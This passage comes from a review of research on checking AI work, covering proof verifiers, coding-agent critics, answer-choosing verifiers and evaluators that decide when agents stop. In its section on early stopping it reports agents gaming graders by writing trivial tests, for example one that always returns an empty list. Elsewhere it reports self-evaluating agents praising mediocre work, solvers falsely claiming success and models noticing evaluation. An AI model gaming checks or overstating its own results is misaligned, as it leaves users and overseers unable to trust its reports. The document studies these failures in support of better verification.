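*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses the same principle to check finished proofs. One model plays two roles. As the proposer, it looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, with the full proof always in view. As the validator, it considers one suspected error at a time and judges it 16 separate times as not a real error, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any suspected error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

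The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of right ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, because Nie and colleagues wanted problems that the checker could not reliably solve. For the last column, they also trained the validator to recognize serious errors.

| Test | One verdict | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | With trained validator |
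|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate contest) | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A zero means that single verdicts rejected too many correct proofs to meet the limit. OSVerify makes many more model calls than a vote of 16. But on the research problems it also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, and extra votes soon stopped helping.

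Suppose 10 of a system's 100 research proofs are right. At the rates in the table, an expert would have to read about 67 proofs accepted by a vote, or 47 accepted by OSVerify without the trained validator, to find nine or ten right ones. That saves a lot of reading, but most of the accepted proofs would still be wrong.

The results may also slightly overstate how well the methods work, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they tested on. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the tests contained 50, 37 and 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one or two false alarms in each.

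Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also describes its use on new research. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OSVerify found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. OSVerify also reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. These cases show that a better checking procedure can find errors that stronger models miss, but not how often it does so.

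Missed errors matter more when a proof has many parts. Liu describes Danus, a system in which several agents prove small results and share each result once a verifier with a fresh context accepts it. On one problem, Danus accumulated 3,157 accepted results, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each of the 499 had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 61%. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, it would be under 1%. Danus records how results depend on each other, so when it withdraws one, it also removes every result that depends on it.

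A checker's rules can also cause errors. Rethlas, another system that Liu describes, has a fresh-context verifier that requires the solver to quote every outside theorem in full. One proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. To avoid reproducing the text, the solver cited a survey instead, but the survey's version left out the part the proof needed. The proof was otherwise correct and took Rethlas 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro working alone gave a wrong one.

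### Checking before the solver has finished

The systems described so far wait for a complete proof, or at least a complete partial result, before checking it, so a solver that makes an early mistake may waste thousands of tokens building on it. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning while the model is still writing.

While a model traces a path through a maze, interwhen regularly starts a copy of it from the same point and prompts the copy to list the moves made so far. A program checks those moves against the maze while the original model keeps writing. The original is interrupted only if a move is illegal. Interwhen then discards everything written since the copy started, tells the model what went wrong and lets it continue from there. After five failed corrections, interwhen returns "No solution" instead of a wrong answer.

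The copy only extracts the moves, and the program checks them. Extraction errors could make the model abandon sound reasoning, but they affected only 0.04% of the maze checks.

In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. With interwhen, Qwen3-30B solved 97.2% of the puzzles and used 61.6% of the tokens it needed with no check. When the same model instead reviewed its finished answers and tried again, it solved 96.1% and used 116.3% of the tokens. This comparison changes both the timing of the check and the type of checker. Bhat and colleagues also compared checks during and after reasoning with the same program and the same limit of four attempts:

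| Task | Check the finished answer | Check during reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Reasoning about a map | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing verified code | 64.0% | 76.5% |

Early checking therefore helped by about 9 to 12 points on these tasks. They suit the method because a program can test partial work against exact rules, which is also why logic puzzles gained more from checking than factual questions did. But most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, according to *frontiermath erdos*, from the research group Epoch AI. No short program can test such a proof while it is in ordinary language.

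### What a proof assistant leaves to check

A proof assistant such as Lean solves this problem by requiring the proof in a formal language, so that a small program called the kernel can check that every step follows from the rules. The kernel would reject the subtraction in the example above, because no rule allows it. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. A model's acceptance is only evidence that a proof is right, because even 64 checks that all accept it can miss the same error.

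Checking proofs with the Lean kernel also makes it less important which model wrote them. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote a proof in ordinary language and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel checked the result, so neither model had to check the other's work. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could review.

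The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what the user asked. Suppose a model translates the earlier claim about x² − x into Lean but declares x to be a whole number. Lean will accept a valid proof, but that proof does not cover x = 2.5. A model or a person still has to compare the statement, and every definition it uses, with the original question.

In research, it can be difficult to tell whether a formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matched the informal one, which checking more lines of the proof could not settle.

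Bhat and colleagues ran into the same problem outside mathematics. They had a model turn the rules for a telecom support agent into checking programs, with Lean proofs that each program matched a formal version of its rule. A person then needed to review only the formal rules. But the written policy was incomplete, so a program could be proved correct and still enforce the wrong rule. For example, the policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 gigabytes of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2.

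Checks based only on the written policy raised the agent's score from 32% to 42%. The score reached 71% after the researchers added rules learned from a few of the agent's runs, and 88% after they also had a small model infer the required actions from each request. Most of the improvement therefore came from specifying more fully what the task required.

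## Does a checker improve the work of coding agents?

Software is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a factual claim. A checker can run a program to see what it does, but no proof kernel can confirm that the program does everything the user asked for.

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments supplied the regular-expression example, compared 17 designs for checking coding agents' work. They tested seven models on selected tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the second of which has agents use a command line for jobs such as setting up a server. Each model attempted each task three times under each design. With no added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

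### Four points at which to check

The first group of designs adds a short paragraph to the initial instructions, telling the solver to run its work as a user would, read the output and fix any faults. The second group sends a similar reminder during the work, either after each edit or every third turn. Without reminders, solvers ran a recognizable check after only about 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again or finishing.

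Completion gates trigger when the solver tries to finish. Some prompt the solver to review or run its changes, while others send a message that the work is incomplete, even though nothing has checked the work. In independent review, a critic starts a new session, tests the work in the solver's sandbox and sends back its findings. The solver then revises once, and the harness accepts the result. Qwen3.7-Plus, a low-cost model, was the critic for all seven solvers.

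The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the cost of a run relative to one with no added check. Costs include the critic and the revisions.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
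| Gate that asks early for a recheck | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13× | 1.20× |
| Gates that reject the work | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

Four more gates prompted for a check only when the solver stopped. They raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and changed it by −0.5 to +1.5 points on SWE-bench. Over all eight gates, the average gain was 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench, compared with 7.7 and 5.4 for the four kinds of independent review. Review also lowered accuracy less often, in 5 of the 56 combinations of model, benchmark and review design, compared with 27 of the 112 combinations with a gate.

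A rejection creates a lot of extra work for the solver because the message contains no details about what is wrong. After a rejection presented as coming from the user, solvers typically took another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. A request to inspect the changes added only four to six steps. Many runs also never reached the gate; with Kimi-K2.7-Code, only 52% did. When the harness sent the same rejection after 80% of the time limit instead of waiting for the solver to stop, the gain on Terminal-Bench rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points.

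A critic searches for problems and gives the solver something specific to fix. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, also costs about a sixth as much per input token as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the solvers, and less than a quarter as much per output token.

### What the critic found

Under its instructions, the critic must list the task's requirements and test each one by running the finished work. It must calculate the expected result independently of the solver's code, and it may not pass a requirement just because the code looks right.

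On the regular-expression task, this led the critic to try a line with the date before the IP address, which the solver had never considered. In another case, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python so that both produced identical files. The solver compared the two programs on valid and invalid transactions, found no differences and declared the job done.

The critic tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored the balance in a field with no place for a sign, so it left out the minus sign. The solver's Python program included it, which made the accounts file one byte too long and broke its fixed format. The solver reproduced the mismatch, changed how its program wrote numbers and passed the benchmark's tests. In a run without a critic, the same model also declared success after its own comparisons, but it failed the tests.

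In both cases, the critic returned an input that made the program fail. The solver could run that input itself, which is more informative than reading a written opinion and helps it recognize a false alarm. But a correct finding is useful only if the solver has time to act on it. On a task about cancelling jobs cleanly, the critic correctly found that GLM-5.2's program did not finish cleaning up, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the solver fixed it.

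### What the critic saw, and how often it looked

Zhang and colleagues varied whether the critic saw only the request and the solver's changes or also the full record of the work. On Terminal-Bench, designs that included the record gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 without it. On SWE-bench, the best design omitted the record and gained 6.6 points, while the worst included it and gained 3.9. Including the record also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default, which is consistent with the UT Austin advice against showing reviewers the solver's explanations, but the Terminal-Bench results favor including it.

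They also tested review on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared each reviewed result with an unreviewed one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the reviewed version more often, by 21.2 percentage points when the critic received only the request and the changes, and by 13.2 points when it received the full record. Much of this preference came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose margins were 82.8 and 71.1 points. The other six models averaged about 11 and 4 points.

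More reviewing raised accuracy further on Terminal-Bench. These results are for a critic that saw the request and the changes:

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

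The first review added 5.9 points, and three more critics added another 3.1. Critic calls cost about $0.14 per run with either four critics or four rounds. Four rounds cost more overall because the solver has to resume work after each one, whereas with four critics it revises only once, after receiving all their findings. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

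### How far these results carry

Zhang and colleagues used small task sets, chosen partly from baseline results. For Terminal-Bench, they ran four of the seven solvers without added checks, then chose 31 of the 89 tasks, aiming to balance tasks the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench, they started with 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty and adjusted the set after seeing baseline results to include tasks with room for improvement. This selection makes differences between designs easier to see, but the gains may be smaller on a full benchmark. If the baseline runs used for selection also served in the comparison, some of the gain could be due to chance, because a task that a model fails through bad luck tends to go better the next time.

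The gains from review also varied widely between models. On SWE-bench, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points, and excluding that model lowers the average gains from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8. Each model had roughly 90 runs per design on each benchmark, so a single run changes a model's score by more than a point.

The same model served as critic throughout, and no design had the solver's own model review the work in a fresh session. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gain from review came from the new context and how much from the different model. The two Qwen solvers, which had a critic from their own model family, gained the most from review on Terminal-Bench, about 15 and 10 points on average. They also gained the most from reminders, so they may have had more errors that were easy to fix. Still, these results give no sign that a critic works less well when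 it comes from the solver's own family.

The benchmarks measured accuracy, not hallucination. Their tests examine the finished work, so a solver that invents a test result can still pass if its code works. A solver that admits failure gets the same score as one that falsely reports success. Fewer failed tasks probably means fewer false claims of success, but this experiment did not count those claims.

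### Why a cheap critic was enough

Qwen3.7-Plus cost less per token than six of the seven solvers, but its reviews raised the solvers' average accuracy. In Song's experiment, the lightweight reviewer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not have this effect and did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Reviewers that only read code had similarly little effect in *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems whether it worked alone, criticized its own code, or had a separate session of the same model review it. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%.

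The most likely explanation for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues' critic could run the code. A model that runs a regular expression gets the matching lines directly instead of having to predict them from the pattern. A weaker model can therefore find a stronger model's error if it tries the right input.

The ability to run code cannot fully explain the critic's larger gain, because solvers at completion gates could also run code and gained less on average. This was probably because they tended to choose tests that fitted their existing assumptions. The critic also had unusually detailed instructions, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that could only read. Their results therefore support giving a critic tools but do not measure how much of the gain came from the tools.

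### Choosing among finished attempts

A verifier that chooses among several attempts, rather than sending work back for repair, can affect the outcome only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

Whole-number scores are often too coarse to separate two long attempts, which can easily get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that a language model assigns to each before it writes one. If the model gives a 60% chance to a score of 4 and a 40% chance to a score of 5, an ordinary judge reports 4, while this method records 4.4. The method uses a 20-point scale and averages repeated judgments on three questions: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the record contains signs of failure.

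In one comparison, two attempts both made a database query faster, but only the correct one included a check on the real database that the new query returned the same results. Over 100 judgments, a judge using whole-number scores from 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt 12 times and called a tie 88 times. The 20-point method produced no ties, but it preferred the wrong attempt 23 times and the correct one 77 times.

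Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and used the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash as a verifier to choose among them. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one attempt succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among single attempts by three different models and reached 78.2%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8% alone, so adding the other two models and the verifier gained only 1.4 points.

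A small model trained to score attempts can do so with less compute. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, trained one with 4 billion parameters on records of real work with users. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, report that only about 4% of these records showed how much of the agent's code survived into the final version, so they had a larger model label every record for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained the small model to predict both the labels and the outcome. The small model scores a run in about a second, according to OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026).

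Wang and colleagues tested the model on the 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. It picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Since the choice makes no difference on the other 352 tasks, the gain on the full benchmark is about 4.7 percentage points.

The eight attempts came from two Claude models, four from each. When the verifier chose among four attempts by one model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from the verifier recognizing which attempts came from the more successful model.

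Wang and colleagues also found that a verifier trained only on benchmark runs was no better than chance at predicting which code would survive in real projects. When choosing among the SWE-bench attempts, it was right 45.6% of the time, which was worse than choosing at random. A verifier trained on one kind of coding work may therefore not be useful on another.

### Why a verifier's accuracy can mislead

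In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter verifier to read the record of a coding run, explain what went right or wrong, and judge whether the run succeeded. Before training, the model accepted almost every run and identified only 51 of 14,704 failures. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after training on explanations written by GPT-5.5, and to 78% after reinforcement learning.

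About 66% of the runs in the test had succeeded, so a verifier that accepted every run would also have been about 66% accurate. The model was still useful after the first stage of training, because 78% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. After the second stage, this rose to 82%, a verifier gain of about 16 points over the 66% baseline.

The finished verifier accepted 85% of successful runs, but also 36% of failed ones. All the runs came from the same coding model in the same harness, so the error rates may differ for other models or harnesses.

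### A verifier that runs its own checks

The verifiers described so far judge a run from its record. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that inspects the finished work and runs tests on it. One model session writes the conditions for success from the request and basic information about the starting files, without seeing the solver's account. This prevents the solver from replacing the user's goal with an easier one, such as passing the supplied tests. A second session looks for conditions that are missing or too strict. Other sessions propose tests, run them and review the evidence, and an ordinary program computes the verdict. A test that crashes or cannot run never counts as a pass.

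Sun and colleagues compared this system with Kwok and colleagues' method. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the system that ran tests chose a successful attempt 30 times, while the one that only read the record did so 24 times.

This is more direct evidence for giving checkers tools, because the model stayed the same. But the system with tools also did far more work, taking tens of minutes per attempt, while each comparison in the reading method took seconds. The reading method's best published result on the same attempts, which used a different model, was equivalent to about 28 of 36, so the advantage of running tests may be smaller than six tasks.

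The system can also check claims while the solver is still working. With these checks, GPT-5.6 Luna found 45 of 50 software vulnerabilities instead of 37, and solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63. It solved 16 of the Terminal-Bench tasks only with the checks and 6 only without them. The checks made runs about ten times slower. On Terminal-Bench, the harness also sent the solver back to work up to three times when it tried to finish without approval, so extra effort may explain part of the gain.

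By running tests, Sun and colleagues' verifier found an error in a solution that Terminal-Bench had accepted. The task asked for fast code to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. Terminal-Bench tested the solution's correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one with very large entries for which rounding made the result wrong. Catching an error like this does not raise a checker's benchmark score, and rejecting the solution may lower it.

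The verifier also made mistakes. It approved a database recovery after comparing the result with a database that the solver had repaired. It rejected a working video program for importing a standard Python module, because the request had named only three other libraries. Both mistakes remained when Sun and colleagues switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra. A test does not help if the checker compares the result with the wrong thing or misreads the request.

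### False alarms in code review

Code review raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a reviewer can comment on anything in a change. An early example was CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained in 2024 to critique code. It helped people find bugs but sometimes described bugs that did not exist.

Newer models have not removed the trade-off. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents built on two leading models and found that agents designed to catch every hidden issue can report so many spurious ones that the real issues are hard to find. A developer then has to investigate each comment.

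Reviewers also miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, collected 584 code changes, each containing a known defect that a reviewer could in principle have spotted. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. A review that reports no problems is therefore weak evidence that a change is sound.

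Results from daily use look better but are harder to interpret. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) describe six months with OpenHands' review bot, which posted more than 1,000 reviews on one of the company's projects. They measured precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopted. A language model judged which suggestions appeared in the final code. By this measure, the bot's precision was approaching that of human reviewers.

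Adopted suggestions are not necessarily correct, though. Developers may accept a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing, and OpenHands offers a tool that has an agent fix whatever the reviewers flag. Wang and Smith counted reviews with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a review that misses a bug and suggests nothing gets a perfect precision score. They report that the average time to merge a change fell by 58%, but other things may have changed over the same period.

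OpenHands pairs the bot with a second agent that runs the software, much as Zhang and colleagues' critic did. The second agent starts servers, opens web pages and sends requests, then posts the commands and screenshots as evidence. If several different approaches fail, it reports what it could not check.

### Reviewers from a second company

Some coding products now include a reviewer from another model family. In April, GitHub (2026) described Rubber Duck, a critic in its Copilot command-line tool that used GPT-5.4 to review the work of Claude models. GitHub reasoned that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots as when it wrote it. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for sessions run by GPT models and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. The solver can ask for a review of its plan, design, code or tests (GitHub, *About the rubber duck agent*), so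 the critic can flag a bad plan before the solver builds on it.

GitHub asks the critic for a short list of important concerns, which should limit false alarms. It tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large and difficult coding problems. *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second opinion* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

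That figure supports using the critic but, like Microsoft's test of Critique, does not show that a second model family was necessary. Closing most of a gap can also be a small improvement, since three-quarters of a four-point gap is only three points.

### When reviewers agree without good reason

A second checker can reduce false alarms by examining the review before the solver acts on it, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for proofs. Qiu and Gill tested this on code with a method called Adversarial Review, in which a reviewer examines the work and a second checker looks for false findings and bugs the reviewer missed. The two exchange messages until they agree or reach five rounds, and the solver changes nothing until they finish.

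This raised accuracy from 77% to 87% on the 105 programming problems where one or two ordinary reviewers had made no difference. A method with three separate reviewers and a fourth model to combine their verdicts reached 82%. Review can help even when checkers only read the code, as long as something filters their findings.

The same method, Adversarial Review, did worse than a single reviewer at writing reviews for people. Qiu and Gill tested it on 100 real code changes and used F1, the same measure as Song, to score how well its comments matched those of human reviewers. It scored 0.457, and the single reviewer scored 0.495.

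Two examples show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer found a real bug and also raised a few doubtful concerns. The second checker agreed with all of them and added another, and the model grading the comments marked three of the five as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the second checker reported a real bug. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the second checker backed down, and the final review left the bug out. A reader who saw only the outcome would have mistaken the agreement for independent confirmation.

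Qiu and Gill then changed the rules of the exchange. The second checker had to agree, cite code that contradicted a finding, or state a concern it could not support with code. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed the bug, or drop the finding. These rules raised F1 to 0.533, the best score of any method they tried. But they wrote the rules after studying failures on this benchmark and tested them on the same 100 changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new changes.

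On all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 71.6% to 75.2%, or 18 more tasks, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one success, the solver was about to patch a charting bug where it appeared instead of fixing its cause. The reviewer missed the mistake, but the second checker noticed it, and the solver fixed the cause.

A speculative comment caused a failure on another task, which asked for one new option in a program that writes tables. The solver passed without review by adding the option in 24 lines. When its work was reviewed, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function. The second checker did not object that this was outside the request, so the solver added the function, removed an existing setting and failed the tests. A rule requiring evidence would not necessarily have prevented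 this, because a concern can be accurate and still fall outside the task. Qiu and Gill suggest also checking whether each finding falls within the request.

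## Does a checker stop a model from giving up or finishing too soon?

In many agent systems, the solver alone decides when the work is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 widely used agent frameworks end a run. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and in Hugging Face's smolagents, when the model submits a final answer. A framework may also limit the number of turns, but reaching the limit doesn't show that the task is complete.

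A second model can decide when the first one stops, and most of the evidence concerns this use. Much less evidence addresses whether a checker helps when a model drops a good line of reasoning or wrongly calls a task impossible.

### Dropping a good line of reasoning

A checker that sees only the final answer can't stop the solver from abandoning a good idea halfway. *SmartSwitch* therefore uses a second model, trained to score reasoning steps, while the solver is still working. When the solver changes approach, the second model rates the approach being dropped. If the rating is high, the harness returns the solver to the point before the switch and prompts it to explore that approach further. This raised scores on difficult mathematics problems. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* also raised accuracy, without a second model, by making the solver less likely to produce words that signal a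 change of approach. Some of the gain from a checker like the one in *SmartSwitch* may therefore come just from discouraging switches.

Models may also reason less when a problem becomes too hard. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, even though they were well below their output limit.

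*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) disputes that the collapse shows a limit on reasoning. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about eight tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 65,500 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Small errors also add up, since a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. Other critics pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

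These objections explain the fall in accuracy better than the fall in effort. A model might write less because it recognizes that the full answer will not fit, which would be sensible, or because it has given up on a puzzle it could solve. A token count does not show which reason applies. The models are also from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Calling a solvable task impossible

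Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river in a small boat. Without tools, it sometimes called solvable versions "logically impossible". When it could run code, its first plan for a much larger version with 20 pairs failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another method and solved the puzzle. GPT-4o could also run code, but it carried out a flawed plan without noticing the error, and only the researchers' simulator detected it.

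This suggests that a false claim of impossibility can come from the solver's lack of tools. But the evidence comes from a few conversations, and code helped o4-mini find solutions as well as test them. No second model reviewed the claim.

Newer models still make this mistake, as GPT-5.2 did when it rejected a true theorem and offered an invalid counterexample. A checker can handle that case well because it only has to test the counterexample. A bare claim that no solution exists is harder to check. A checker that looks for a solution and fails may have the same weakness as the solver. It can still reject the claim if the record shows that the solver made too little effort.

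### Why agents finish too soon

One suggested cause is "context anxiety", the habit of wrapping up work when the text limit seems near. Anthropic found it so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that summarizing the conversation to free up space did not solve the problem. Starting a new session solved it without a checker, provided the model first left a note of its progress and the next steps. The habit was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, even without new sessions or a checker.

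Anthropic also found that agents asked to evaluate their own work confidently praised it even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design work. A separate evaluator was lenient at first too, but Anthropic found it much easier to make the evaluator skeptical than to make the solver critical of itself.

A third explanation, from Fu's 2026 post *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, is that an agent aims for the lowest standard it expects a grader to accept. Fu trained and evaluated coding agents that would guess which tests a grader was likely to run, write a few easy ones, and stop once those passed. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent writes a test checking that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The function passes without the agent tampering with any test.

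Fu says this gets worse as models become more capable, and that forcing the agent to keep going or giving it better training examples helps a lot. Fu gives no measurements. One result Fu cites fits the explanation poorly. In an OpenAI experiment, after training, a model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 20.6% of safety tests, up from 2%. On tests of ability, which are closer to coding tasks, the share stayed at zero, though the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

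If Fu is right, a checker that accepts the solver's own tests will help little, so checkers should set their own conditions for success, as Sun and colleagues' verifier does.

### An evaluator that decides when a run may end

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained a separate evaluator in May 2026. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains how it works. The user types the command "/goal" followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". The condition also serves as the instruction that starts the work. Each time Claude finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

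| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance |
| Met | The harness clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | The harness clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason |

The "impossible" verdict may have been added later, since VentureBeat's report on the launch described only two verdicts, done and not done. The loop also stops if Claude replies to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. The harness then returns control to the user with the goal still set. Users can add a limit to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the evaluator also has to judge from the conversation whether that limit has been reached.

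The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can detect a problem only if the conversation shows it, such as when Claude runs a test and it fails. VentureBeat describes an agent that appeared to have moved a company's code to a new system successfully, but several parts had never been compiled, and people took days to notice. Claude Code's evaluator would catch this only if the condition required every part to compile and the conversation showed that some had not.

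Anthropic therefore advises users to name a measurable result, say how Claude should prove it, and list anything that must not change. Users who want a more direct check can add a stop hook, which controls whether Claude can finish and can run a script after every turn. The script can run the tests itself, so the check doesn't depend on what Claude chose to run.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command with the same name, but the solver itself decides when to stop. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. Neither company's guide reports how often its feature ends a run correctly, so it is unclear which design works better.

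### How well models judge completion

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of checker on 120 runs in which agents had used desktop programs. People first judged whether each run had succeeded. A model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It matched the human verdict on 95 runs, while a program that read the application's data matched on 113.

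Many of the mistakes were hard to see. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost the same in a screenshot. The comparison therefore reflects both what each checker could see and the difference between a model and a program. A model with access to the spreadsheet file might have done better.

The programs, which AI had written, also needed correcting. Their agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after repairs. Wei and colleagues found the faults by comparing the programs' verdicts with a model's on 450 easy practice tasks. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and in 76 of those the program or its instructions were at fault. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of these 76. A model judge can therefore help test a programmed check even if it is less reliable as the final judge. Wei and colleagues excluded tasks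 that needed visual judgment, such as whether an arrow connects the right boxes, because programs could not check those reliably.

Agreement with people does not show whether a judge lets runs end too soon or keeps finished ones going. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, measured both errors on small artificial data tasks, such as looking up a value or adding up totals. Each run started from either a finished state or an unfinished one that the agent could still fix. The main test compared several ways to decide when to stop:

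| What decides | Unfinished runs ended too soon | Finished runs kept going | Tasks completed with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic with quick approval rules | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Model that reads the full record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Program that checks the evidence | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the second row, stopped fewer runs too soon than the existing critic, but it rejected so much finished work that fewer tasks were completed. Like Claude Code's evaluator, it judged from a record without running anything itself. A newer model might make fewer mistakes.

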